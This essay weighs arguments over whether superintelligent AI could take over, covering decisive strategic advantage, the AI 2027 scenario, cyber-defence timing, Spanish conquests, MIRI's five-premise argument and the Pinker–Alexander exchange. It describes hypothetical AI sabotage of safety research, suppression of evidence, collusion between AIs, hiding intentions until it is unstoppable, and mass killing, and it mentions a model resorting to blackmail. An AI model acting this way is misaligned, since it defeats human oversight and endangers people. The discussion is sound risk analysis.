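The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks people confuse intelligence with power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) writes that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire.

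A reader replied that a superintelligence would be more like Britain than like Trevithick, because thousands of nearly identical copies could work towards the same goals, with a physicist's knowledge and a politician's feel for people. This is a good reply to the comparison with lone geniuses, although the copies would still need someone to give them access to factories and offices. Patel expects them to get it as automated firms outcompete everyone else. AI would then gain a great deal of power without any secret plan, because customers and investors preferred it.

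### Can people with AI tools keep up?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that people would have other AIs to help them against a hostile one. They distinguish AIs with long-term goals, such as increasing a company's value over a decade, from AIs that do shorter jobs whose results someone can check, such as designing a bridge. People could use the second kind against the first. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and they doubt that the all-AI firm would have much of an advantage.

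Barak and Edelman's main reason is that intelligence helps less as plans get longer. They expect long-range outcomes in business and politics to be as hard to predict as next month's weather, because chance events and other people's reactions accumulate. They also cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and members of parliament about 0.7, while doctors scored 1.2. They argue that if companies gained much from leaders who process information quickly, they would choose them from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers.

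The Swedish scores are weak evidence about superintelligence, because all of these men fall within the human range. Medical schools also select students partly by examination, so doctors would score well even if intelligence mattered no more in medicine than in business. And the heads of the larger companies scored higher than the heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees, who were only 0.4 above average.

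The point about long plans is stronger, but an agent that can correct its course doesn't need a ten-year plan, just as a pinball player doesn't need to predict twelve bounces. It could win by doing better in a long series of short exchanges, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to be extremely good at short tasks. Their argument therefore requires people's own AIs to be about as good at those tasks as the hostile one, and to remain loyal. They write that short-term systems "cannot by design have any long-term goals", although they admit in a footnote that training might produce such goals by accident. They were writing when GPT-3 was a leading example of AI and learning by trial and error had worked mostly in games. Models can now complete tasks that take people days, so it is harder to separate short-term systems from long-term ones.

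### When a lead becomes decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let a single actor overcome all opposition combined. Whether a lead is that large depends on the opposition as well as the leader. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology capable of dominating the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Similarly, an AI that could overpower the world of 2026 might fail in a world full of AIs nearly as capable.

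In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale proposes asking who could use a supposed route to dominance, what materials it needs, how long the actor would have to control the AI, and what could counter it. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, for example, while a cyberweapon needs only a computer. A rogue employee with a few hours' access to a superintelligence might therefore manage a cyberattack but could not build a nuclear weapon.

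A small lead can become a large one if progress accelerates. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the ratio between the leader and the others stays the same if every AI improves exponentially, but increases if growth is faster than exponential.

Suppose two developers follow the same path, one of them a month behind. If capability doubles every three months, the leader is always 2^(1/3), or 1.26, times as capable. Now suppose capability grows in proportion to 1/(T − t), where t is the present time in months and T is the date at which the formula would reach infinity. The leader's advantage is then

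(T − t + 1)/(T − t) = 1 + 1/(T − t).

A year before T, the leader is only 1.08 times as capable. A month before, it is twice as capable, and three days before, it is eleven times as capable. Actual growth would have to slow before T, so the size of the final lead depends on how long the acceleration lasts. Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by a hundred. Whoever made the discovery first could use it to find the next improvements before anyone else.

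In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive lead even if progress is gradual. Many people expect rivals to prevent this. He summarised their reasons: one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, new ideas spread through trade and theft, and coalitions would form against the leader. But faster progress makes a lead of a given length a bigger advantage. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, an army one year ahead would have weapons that its rivals would need ten years to develop at today's pace.

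The leader would also have to use its advantage. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not take over the world. Walker's *Superintelligent takeover* attributes this to "quintessentially human considerations" that might not restrain an AI. But there were also practical reasons. The Soviet Union had an enormous army in Europe, and the United States had only about nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947. The Americans knew how to build more but had to wait for factories to produce the material.

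### The race ending of AI 2027

AI 2027, which Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known attempt to describe an AI takeover step by step. In the story, researchers at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, find signs that its model Agent-4 is working against them. Copies of Agent-4 get better at some safety research when the researchers add random noise to them, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. But a Chinese company is only two months behind, and a committee of OpenBrain leaders and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. The story splits into two endings at this decision. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

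| Date | What happens | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | The committee keeps Agent-4 running despite the warnings | Human consent |
| November 2027 | 300,000 copies of Agent-4, thinking 60 times as fast as people, design a successor called Agent-5 that serves their goals | Intelligence, and chips OpenBrain already owns |
| December 2027 to mid-2028 | Agent-5 suppresses evidence against itself, advises senior officials and goes on sale to the public | Intelligence and human consent |
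| 2028 | America and China waive regulations so that AI can direct new factories, which make a million robots a month by the end of the year | Human consent, resources and time |
| 2029 | The two countries' AIs secretly make a deal, and a jointly designed successor replaces them | Intelligence, human consent, and AIs that choose to cooperate |
| 2030 | The successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons and uses drones against the survivors | Resources that it has built up by then |

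Speed gives the AIs an advantage whenever people hesitate. If a committee takes two weeks to decide, each copy of Agent-4 has the equivalent of more than two years to think.

But the plot of AI 2027 depends on human consent as well as intelligence. Consent appears in four of the six rows, and according to the summary, "humans voluntarily give autonomy to seemingly aligned AIs". In 2027, Agent-5 doesn't attempt a coup, because people could probably still switch it off. Kokotajlo and his colleagues write that the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

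The race ending is therefore consistent with most of Lee's objections to a secret robot army. The factories still need workers, materials, permission and time. But the governments grant permission and investors provide the money because each country believes the other is building terrifying weapons. Nobody reports the factories because the authorities want them, so the AI has to hide only what it intends to do with them.

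This is a good answer to the claim that people would notice preparations for a takeover, but it also requires people to keep consenting for more than two years. In the story, a whistleblower gives the warnings to the *New York Times*, Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause. These pressures fade because the economy booms and no disaster follows. That could happen, but each pressure is also a chance for people to change course, and in the other ending the committee decides to slow down. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say they aren't attached to this particular sequence and explored many others. An AI that lost one vote might find another route, so preventing what one row of the table describes wouldn't necessarily make people safe.

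### Whose side would the other AIs be on?

In the race ending of AI 2027, people receive cures for most diseases but no comparable improvement in their defences. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) thinks this is inconsistent. If medicine has advanced that far by 2029, he argues, people should also have much better protection against engineered diseases, perhaps including a wearable device that makes treatments on the spot. He asks what would happen if both sides got "AI superpowers".

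In the discussion under *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered that he would agree if an aligned superintelligence were competing with the hostile ones. But if every superintelligence is hostile and they are working together, no trustworthy AI is available to build the defences. Another commenter pointed out that the AIs could build a crucial defence badly or not at all. The commenter added that hundreds of leading AI companies might not help, because they would all train their models with similar methods and data.

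An example with invented numbers shows how much this similarity matters. Suppose each of five companies has a 20 per cent chance of building a disloyal AI. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five AIs are disloyal is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If a shared flaw in the training method makes them fail together, the chance is one in five. The defenders that Barak and Edelman and Buterin describe would almost always have some honest help in the first case, but would face a serious risk of having none in the second.

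Disloyal AIs might also betray one another. In AI 2027, the Chinese AI has different goals from Agent-5, so the two are not automatically allies. They agree to design a successor that will serve both, and each side gradually installs it while watching the other do the same. If one side cheats when the successor runs 30 per cent of its infrastructure, it must fight that 30 per cent as well as everything the other side has. Human governments have no comparable way to build enforcement into a treaty.

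Such a deal works only if both AIs know how to give a successor exactly the goals they agreed on. People could also offer an AI a deal, as the Americans do in the slowdown ending when they secure the Chinese AI's cooperation by promising it resources in deep space. Everyone needs a partner, as in the three-player coin game. People have a lot to offer a partner while they own the chips and power stations, but very little by 2029 in the race ending.

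The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, also considered a closer race in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). There, two American rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. This scenario is closer to how the industry looked at the start of 2026. With more AIs of similar strength, both people and each hostile AI have more potential allies.

### When attackers speed up and defenders don't

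Computer security is an early test of whether defenders can keep up. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* predicts that AI will master cyberwarfare before it can produce biological weapons, and that governments will then face intense pressure to step in.

Suppose attackers and defenders learn of a software flaw on the same day. Attackers need *a* days to exploit it, and defenders need *r* days to repair it. The system is exposed for *r* − *a* days, or not at all if the repair comes first. If the defenders learn of the flaw *h* days before the attackers, the exposure falls to *r* − *a* − *h*. The numbers in this table are invented.

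| | Days to attack | Days to repair | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speed | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Only the attackers speed up | 1 | 60 | 59 |
| Both become ten times faster | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Only the defenders become ten times faster | 30 | 6 | 0 |
| Fast attackers, but defenders start 60 days earlier | 1 | 60 | 0 |

In the second row, an AI that works thirty times faster than human attackers adds only 29 days of exposure, and the slow repair accounts for the rest. In the third row, three days of exposure may not be ten times safer than thirty, because attackers who do everything ten times faster could cause as much damage in three days as they used to cause in a month.

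Organisations were slow to fix software flaws before AI became good at finding them. Microsoft released a patch 59 days before the WannaCry attack of May 2017, but many organisations, including British hospitals, still had unprotected computers when the attack came. In 2024 the telecoms company Verizon reported that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on an American government list of flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Widespread attempts to exploit such flaws typically appeared within five days.

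In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. It let large technology companies and the maintainers of important free software use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When the project began, more than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. This was partly because it had found them so recently, but it also means that one AI had found flaws much faster than people could fix them.

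Some defenders kept up. In a single release that month, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that the model had found in its Firefox browser, and most copies of Firefox update themselves. But a hospital scanner or a pump at a waterworks may run the same software for years, because the owner can't easily switch it off or has to test every change. AI can write a patch in minutes, but it doesn't shorten that delay, so by Amdahl's law the total repair time barely falls. Publishing the patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to locate the flaw.

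Barak and Edelman suggest that AI tools could provide a more lasting defence by helping people write far more software with a mathematical proof that it is secure. No attacker, however intelligent, can make a correctly proved program do what the proof rules out, but the proof covers only what people thought to specify.

Korman objects to defining superintelligence as an AI so clever that it can bypass any security control. That definition makes control impossible from the start, so no patch or proof could count as evidence that control is possible. He is right that it assumes what advocates of the catastrophe case need to show. They could instead predict that defenders will respond too slowly, which could at least be tested by measuring how long repairs take. The evidence so far supports that prediction for old equipment that owners rarely update, but much less for browsers.

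### Drones over Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has shown how quickly opponents can respond to each other's inventions. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told the US Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite signals, had hit its targets about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later the figure was 6 per cent, because Russian forces had learned to jam the signals. Patt estimated that a new weapon worked at its best for only about two weeks.

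Drones went through the same cycle. Both armies jammed the radio links between drones and their pilots, so engineers switched frequencies, and the other side then jammed the new ones. In 2024 Russian forces began to use drones that trail a thin optical fibre several kilometres long. The pilot's commands travel through the fibre, so there is no radio signal to jam. Ukraine soon produced its own, and both sides hung nets over important roads to catch them.

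The sceptics' prediction fits this history well. A clever design gave its owner an advantage for weeks or months, and the response was sometimes as simple as a fishing net. But both sides had factories, foreign suppliers and skilled engineers, each could recover and study the other's crashed drones, and neither was thinking sixty times faster than the other. Patt's six weeks would be almost seven years of thinking time for each copy of Agent-4, which could design many replacements before anyone learned to jam the first drone. Testing and manufacturing them would take longer, and a force that ran out of drones while it waited for new ones could still lose.

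### What won the Spanish conquests?

Advocates often cite the Spanish conquests in the Americas as evidence that a small group can defeat an empire. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell a little over two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca ruler, Atahualpa, in front of an army of many thousands.

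A comment on Lee's article in Understanding AI points out that the Spaniards were no more intelligent than the people they conquered, and attributes their success to disease and to the guns and metal tools they brought. Without the guns and tools, the commenter argues, they would have needed decades to make such weapons from scratch. An advocate can reply that a superintelligence would have an intellectual advantage that Cortés lacked, though a sceptic can answer that Cortés arrived with his cannon, whereas an AI might have to persuade someone to build them.

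Cortés's weapons and horses helped him conquer the Aztecs, but they weren't enough by themselves. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of his men, despite their steel swords, guns and horses. The survivors fled to Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state that had long been at war with the Aztecs, and its leaders chose to shelter them. Smallpox then swept through the Aztec capital and killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. When Cortés returned in 1521, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies. He also had reinforcements and thirteen new ships for the lake around the city, so nobody can say exactly how much the epidemic or the allies contributed. But without Tlaxcala's help, his expedition would probably have ended in 1520.

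Disease and division also helped Pizarro. An epidemic, possibly smallpox, had probably killed Atahualpa's father, and Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his brother. Pizarro was better informed, since he probably knew that Cortés had taken the Aztec ruler Moctezuma hostage, while Atahualpa is unlikely to have heard of Mexico. This advantage came from knowledge more than from intelligence, and an AI that had read every history book would have it too.

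The conquered peoples learned quickly when they had the chance. In 1536 the Inca ruler Manco rebelled, and his troops destroyed several Spanish columns by rolling boulders onto them in mountain passes. Some of his men rode captured horses. The rebels failed to retake Cuzco, partly because local allies fought for the Spaniards, but an Inca state survived in the forest until 1572. The Mapuche of southern Chile adopted horses and long pikes, killed the Spanish governor in 1598 and drove the settlers out of their territory, most of which remained independent until the 1880s.

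People also tend to cite the conquests that worked. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and four of them survived. Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro at the capture of Atahualpa, took about 600 men to Florida in 1539. He had weapons similar to Pizarro's, more soldiers, and experience of how to seize a ruler. He died three years later without conquering anything, and only about half of his men reached Mexico. De Soto did seize chiefs, but each ruled only a small territory, so capturing one never gave him control of the rest. In AI 2027 the governments of both America and China come to rely on a single AI for advice, weapons and factories, which would make them much more like the Inca empire than like Florida.

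## Is AI catastrophe a logical deduction or an empirical forecast?

Historical conquests won't settle the dispute, because the examples of Cortés and de Soto support opposite sides. But the strongest defenders of the catastrophe argument reason to human extinction mainly from general claims about goals, training and intelligence rather than from history, which can make their conclusion look more like a theorem than a forecast.

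### The argument in five premises

The clearest short version is MIRI's *The Problem*. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. It put the essay on its website in February 2025 and on LessWrong that August. The reasoning fits into five premises and a conclusion:

1. Unless governments intervene, developers will build a superintelligence with something like present methods.
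2. A superintelligence will persistently pursue long-term goals.
3. If developers build it with present methods, those goals will not be the ones they intended.
4. A superintelligence that persistently pursues unintended goals will wipe out or permanently disempower humanity if it can.
5. It will be able to.

Therefore, unless governments intervene, a superintelligence will wipe out or permanently disempower humanity.

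The argument's premises are that, if governments do nothing, developers will build a superintelligence with present methods, it will persistently pursue goals that nobody intended, it will destroy or disempower us if it can, and it will be able to. The conclusion is that a superintelligence will destroy or disempower us if governments do nothing. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

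Adding the missing premises makes almost any argument valid, but someone still has to defend those premises. A premise is conceptual if we can settle it by working out what its terms imply, and empirical if we have to find out what the world is like.

| Premise | MIRI's main support | Conceptual or empirical? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will build a superintelligence | AI soon passed the best humans at Go and other tasks, and human brains are far from optimal | Empirical |
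| It will persistently pursue goals | Nobody can finish a long, difficult task without returning to it after setbacks | Partly conceptual |
| Its goals will be unintended | Training rewards behaviour and can't install a particular goal | Empirical |
| Unintended goals will make it destroy us if it can | Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and no rivals | Partly conceptual |
| It will be able to | A faster-thinking civilisation would have far better technology | Empirical |

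Even the partly conceptual premises depend on facts. MIRI writes that solving problems over a long period is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". That is nearly true by definition if it means that, to finish a bridge, a builder must keep returning to the work after floods and strikes. But a good builder also stops when the client cancels the contract. We need evidence about training to know whether it produces an AI that stops or one that resists cancellation.

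The premise about destroying humanity has a similar gap. An AI that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible can always use more chips, and being switched off would end its work. Resources and survival are therefore useful for that goal, and MIRI is right that they are useful for very many others. That doesn't imply the AI would seize resources, because its goals might also include leaving people alone. MIRI replies that most possible goals would be very bad for us, and compares them to lottery tickets, most of which lose. But developers don't draw goals at random, so the proportion of bad goals among all possible ones matters less than which goals training tends to produce.

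Such an argument can still justify great confidence if someone has measured what the premises describe. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk criticising Bostrom's book of the same name, begins with the physicists who were preparing to test the first atomic bomb in 1945. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release 17.7 million electronvolts of energy, so the physicists had to check whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. They had no earlier explosion to learn from, but they calculated that it would not, because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions well and could estimate how fast the fireball would lose heat. Nobody has comparable laws for how an AI's goals develop as it becomes more capable.

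### From more intelligent to more powerful

The last premise is that an AI far more intelligent than humans would be able to overpower everyone. MIRI defends it by asking readers to imagine such an AI as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed. MIRI writes that they would make another two hundred years of scientific progress each week.

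Ten thousand weeks is 192 years, so this figure is correct only if scientific work consists entirely of thinking. MIRI then admits that new technology often needs tests, which would slow the scientists down. Amdahl's law shows how much this slowdown matters.

| Share of research time spent waiting for the physical world | Speed-up from thinking 10,000 times faster | Progress in one week |
|---|---|---|
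| None | 10,000 times | 192 years |
| 0.1 per cent | 909 times | 17 years |
| 1 per cent | 99 times | 1.9 years |
| 10 per cent | 10 times | 10 weeks |
| 50 per cent | 2 times | 2 weeks |

Making two years' progress per week would still give an enormous lead, while doubling the pace of progress would probably leave everyone else time to respond. MIRI expects the scientists to spend less time waiting for experiments by planning as carefully as the designers of space probes, who run cheap simulations so that they need few expensive tests. It also expects them to prefer tiny machines or engineered microbes, which could run experiments much faster than people can. Both ideas are plausible, but they are engineering forecasts, and the speedup could differ between software, medicine and weapons.

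MIRI also compares a superintelligence to a modern army fighting one from the eleventh century. The modern army would certainly win. People in the eleventh century were about as intelligent as we are, but they lacked the inventions, mines and factories accumulated over the nine hundred years since. The comparison supports the claim that better technology brings military power, but MIRI still has to show how quickly greater intelligence would produce that technology.

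### What happened to the gorillas

Other advocates defend the same step with a comparison to gorillas, whose fate now depends on what people do. MIRI's essay doesn't mention gorillas. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (Brock, 2026) traces the comparison to a 2015 radio interview with Nick Bostrom. Bostrom said that intelligence explains people's power over other animals, so machines more intelligent than people "could be very powerful relative to us".

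Brock objects that the comparison gives listeners a picture of helplessness without identifying which abilities produce it or how they become power over people who resist. An Astral Codex Ten reader made a related point in a discussion of nanotechnology: "a human plus a fire, forge, and iron kills a tiger".

The history of humans and gorillas supports that reader's view. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for nearly all of that time people had modern brains but posed no obvious threat to gorillas as a species. The danger came in the last two centuries, with guns, logging, mines and a human population in the billions. All of these required intelligence, but they also required knowledge and tools that people took a very long time to build up.

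An AI, however, could start with what people have already written and the tools they have made, so it might make in years the progress that took our ancestors millennia. The long delay in the gorillas' case is therefore less reassuring than it seems.

Gorillas also never had the advantages that people now have over AI. They didn't design people, choose their upbringing or own the food supply. And gorillas are only one example. People have an even larger lead in intelligence over rats, but after centuries of trying to exterminate them, have succeeded mainly on islands. Rats are small and numerous and breed fast, so the outcome depends a good deal on the weaker side's traits.

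The gorillas' fate is better evidence for the premise about unintended goals than for the premise that a superintelligence would become so powerful. Hardly anyone wanted gorillas to become endangered, but people endangered them in pursuit of timber, meat and farmland. MIRI uses crabgrass on a construction site to make the same point, that a powerful agent can destroy something it has nothing against. On the premise about power, the gorillas show only that a lead in intelligence can end in domination, and Bostrom, who writes "could", claims no more than that.

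### The charge of unfalsifiability

Critics have concentrated on the premise that an AI's goals will be wrong. The best-known recent criticism is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. It argues against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI that defends the same conclusion as MIRI's essay.

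Yudkowsky and Soares predict that current methods will produce AIs with alien preferences. As evidence, they cite six kinds of misbehaviour, including an Anthropic model resorting to blackmail and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are familiar human behaviours. They add that such behaviour is rare in AIs, and that millions of people use AI every day without seeing it plot to kill everyone.

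Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because companies trained the models to seem friendly and many different goals could lead an AI to act that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this argument to suspecting a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, and most conceivable motives for sharing them may not even be generous, but nobody would take the idea of a plot seriously without specific evidence.

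Suppose, with invented numbers, that serious misbehaviour in safety tests has an 80 per cent chance if the alien-goals theory is true and a 40 per cent chance if it is false. By Bayes' rule, seeing the misbehaviour doubles the odds in favour of the theory. Good behaviour then has a 20 per cent chance if the theory is true and a 60 per cent chance if it is false, so seeing it cuts the odds to a third of what they were. Anyone who counts blackmail as support for the theory must therefore count years of good behaviour against it. The defenders could consistently hold that neither is strong evidence, but then they would have to give up their list of six.

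Barnett and colleagues are therefore right to ask what observation would have counted against the theory. Their cookie example is less convincing. We trust coworkers because we have long experience of how people with similar upbringings behave when they could do harm, but nobody has seen how any AI behaves when it could take over the world.

S.K., who annotated the whole essay on LessWrong, similarly replies that no existing model could survive without people, so even one with hostile goals would gain nothing by attacking them now. S.K. also argues that human-like drives would offer little reassurance, since ordinary human drives did not stop Germans from supporting the Nazis. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed that the word "alien" is a distraction, because a single superintelligent person with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. These are good replies. The catastrophe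 argument requires goals that conflict with human survival, but those goals need not be strange.

Another commenter there defended reasoning without direct evidence. The commenter wrote that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, and that when researchers do produce it in weaker ones, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. The commenter concluded that logical and structural arguments are "still valid epistemic tools". They are, but a valid argument gives its conclusion only as much support as its premises have. Asking for an experiment may miss the point if someone has shown that an AI with a certain kind of goal would resist correction, but we should want one when the claim is that training will produce such an AI.

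The two sides come closest to a testable disagreement over the analogy with evolution. MIRI points out that natural selection "trained" people to leave descendants, but gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which stopped being a good guide to healthy food once people could make sweets. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could influence brains only through genes, which contain far less information than a brain learns in a lifetime. Training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, so they compare it to a child's upbringing. Someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will usually condemn it too. Researchers can test which comparison is better by training models towards known goals and observing them in unfamiliar situations, though success with weak models would not settle how a much stronger one would behave.

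That last gap is also in dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers have to succeed on the first try, because they can't correct a superintelligence that is able to kill them. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AIs, like Microsoft, would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world, and people could find and fix their faults. They point out that OpenAI's models became more obedient from GPT-1 to GPT-5. This is a good argument against a sudden leap from harmless to unstoppable. It is weaker if an AI behaves well throughout the middle period because it is waiting until it can't be stopped, as the AIs in AI 2027 do.

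Amodei made a more sympathetic version of the complaint in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He argued that the pessimists mistake a vague conceptual argument, full of hidden assumptions, for definitive proof. One of those assumptions is that an AI will single-mindedly pursue a narrow goal. In practice, he wrote, models pick up a wide range of human-like personalities from the text they learn from. He still sees a serious risk that a messier mixture of motives could also go wrong.

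### How certain do the defenders claim to be?

Most of MIRI's essay is written as a forecast, which could be wrong, rather than as a proof. MIRI considers a superintelligence "very likely" to have goals and "very likely" to have the wrong ones, and it calls extinction the "expected outcome". If governments take no aggressive action soon, MIRI's research leaders would put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%".

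Other sentences leave no room for doubt. Near the end, MIRI writes, "If anyone builds ASI [artificial superintelligence], everyone dies," and it titles its last premise "ASI will be able to destroy us". Amodei's complaint fits these sentences much better than it fits the rest of the essay.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Problem* objected that the essay relies on AI becoming superhuman very quickly and that some of its arguments for this are invalid. The commenter would have been less critical if MIRI had concluded only that AI seems extremely dangerous and our survival uncertain. Many researchers would accept that weaker conclusion. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10 per cent or more. Researchers have no proven skill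 at forecasting such things, so the survey is better evidence of what experts believe than of what will happen.

Forecasters should also state what would show that their forecast had failed. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposed that people on LessWrong should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 still feels basically the same as in June 2025. Valentine worried that they might otherwise go on saying forever that dangerous AI is just around the corner. Setting such a deadline is a good way to test predictions about dates, but it wouldn't test the rest of the argument, because all the premises about what a superintelligence would do could be true even if nobody builds one until 2060.

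### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate after Pinker called fears of AI catastrophe preposterous. Pinker (2026) declined on 26 September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He wrote that debates reward clever put-downs and reduce complicated issues to two sides, and that bets should be about verifiable predictions, not an audience's vote. He still called most of the scenarios preposterous, including one in which an AI turns our bodies into paperclips.

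Pinker's first argument was that an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. He accused the pessimists of treating intelligence instead as a quantity of power that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine.

Alexander replied on 6 October that his case doesn't depend on anything so philosophical. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will surpass humans. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but knows of no good reason to expect that to happen at or just below the human level.

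He also argued that different mental skills are correlated. Psychologists call this pattern in people *g*, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, other primates and birds. Among AI models, the best translators are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in those skills.

The comparison between generations of AI is weaker evidence for *g* than it looks. Later models had more chips, more data and more engineers, so nearly every skill would have improved even if the skills had nothing in common. Cars have become faster, safer and quieter since 1950, but no single quantity inside a car explains all three. Still, the pattern makes it reasonable to expect the next model to be better at many things at once, which is most of what Alexander needs for his argument.

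Other writers agree with Pinker about measurement. Brock (2026) writes in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts "has never been earned", and cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who said in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. The philosopher Tim Crane also rejects a single scale in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026).

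But we can often rank two systems without a scale. If one is better at every skill that matters, it ranks higher however we weigh the skills. GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 in this way. A person and a current AI are harder to rank because the AI may be better at proving theorems and the person at choosing experiments, so the ranking depends on the weights. A superintelligence would be far better than people at nearly every skill, so it would rank higher under almost any weighting. Pinker's objection makes it harder to predict when AI will reach that point and which skills will lag, but it doesn't show that such a system is impossible.

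His claim about observation is true, and MIRI accepts a version of it by conceding that inventors need tests. The risk depends on how tightly observation limits an AI. An AI can't work out some theories without the right data, as the falling-apple debate showed, but it might not need new science to gain power if people were willing to hand over control of factories and computers. A limit on knowledge protects people only if the AI needs to know something it can't find out in time.

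Alexander also used Pinker's forecasting record against him. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (Aaronson, 2022) describes an earlier email debate on the subject in which both took part. Pinker and others were more struck by GPT-3's blunders, such as its failure to reliably add one trophy to two, while Aaronson and Alexander were more struck by its abilities. In 2023 Pinker still doubted that AI would improve exponentially. By October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. This record is a good reason to distrust Pinker's guesses about what AI will be unable to do, but it provides very little evidence about whether a capable AI would be hostile or could defeat everyone who opposed it.

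In his second reply, on 23 November, Pinker addressed Alexander's estimate that the chance of AI wiping out humanity is between one in five and one in three. Pinker noted that this is higher than Marco Rubio's betting-market odds of winning the 2028 Republican nomination. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a mock verdict in the novelist's voice, quotes Pinker's description of such figures as "moods with decimal points". Robbins also observes that both men think AI is dangerous and needs regulation, and that neither wants to ban it.

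Pinker has a point, because nobody can check a forecast of human extinction against a record of past cases. But a probability can still commit someone to a bet. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. Ignoring interest, that is a good deal for Yudkowsky only if he thinks the chance of doom by then is above one half. Calling the number a mood also gives no reason to think the risk is smaller.

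### Multiplying the odds

How someone lays out the problem can matter as much as what they believe about its parts. In a comment reproduced in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, Pinker complained that the pessimists build a chain of abstract reasoning by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Every link in such a chain has to hold. MIRI, by contrast, describes an AI that prepares many takeover attempts at once, of which "only one of them needs to work".

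If *n* independent premises each have probability *p*, the chance that all are true is *p*ⁿ. If *n* independent routes each lead to disaster with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The last two columns of the table show how much these chances can change if we don't assume independence.

| What has to happen | Chance of each | If independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
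|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five premises are true | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| All five premises are true | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.6 |
| At least one of five routes leads to disaster | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

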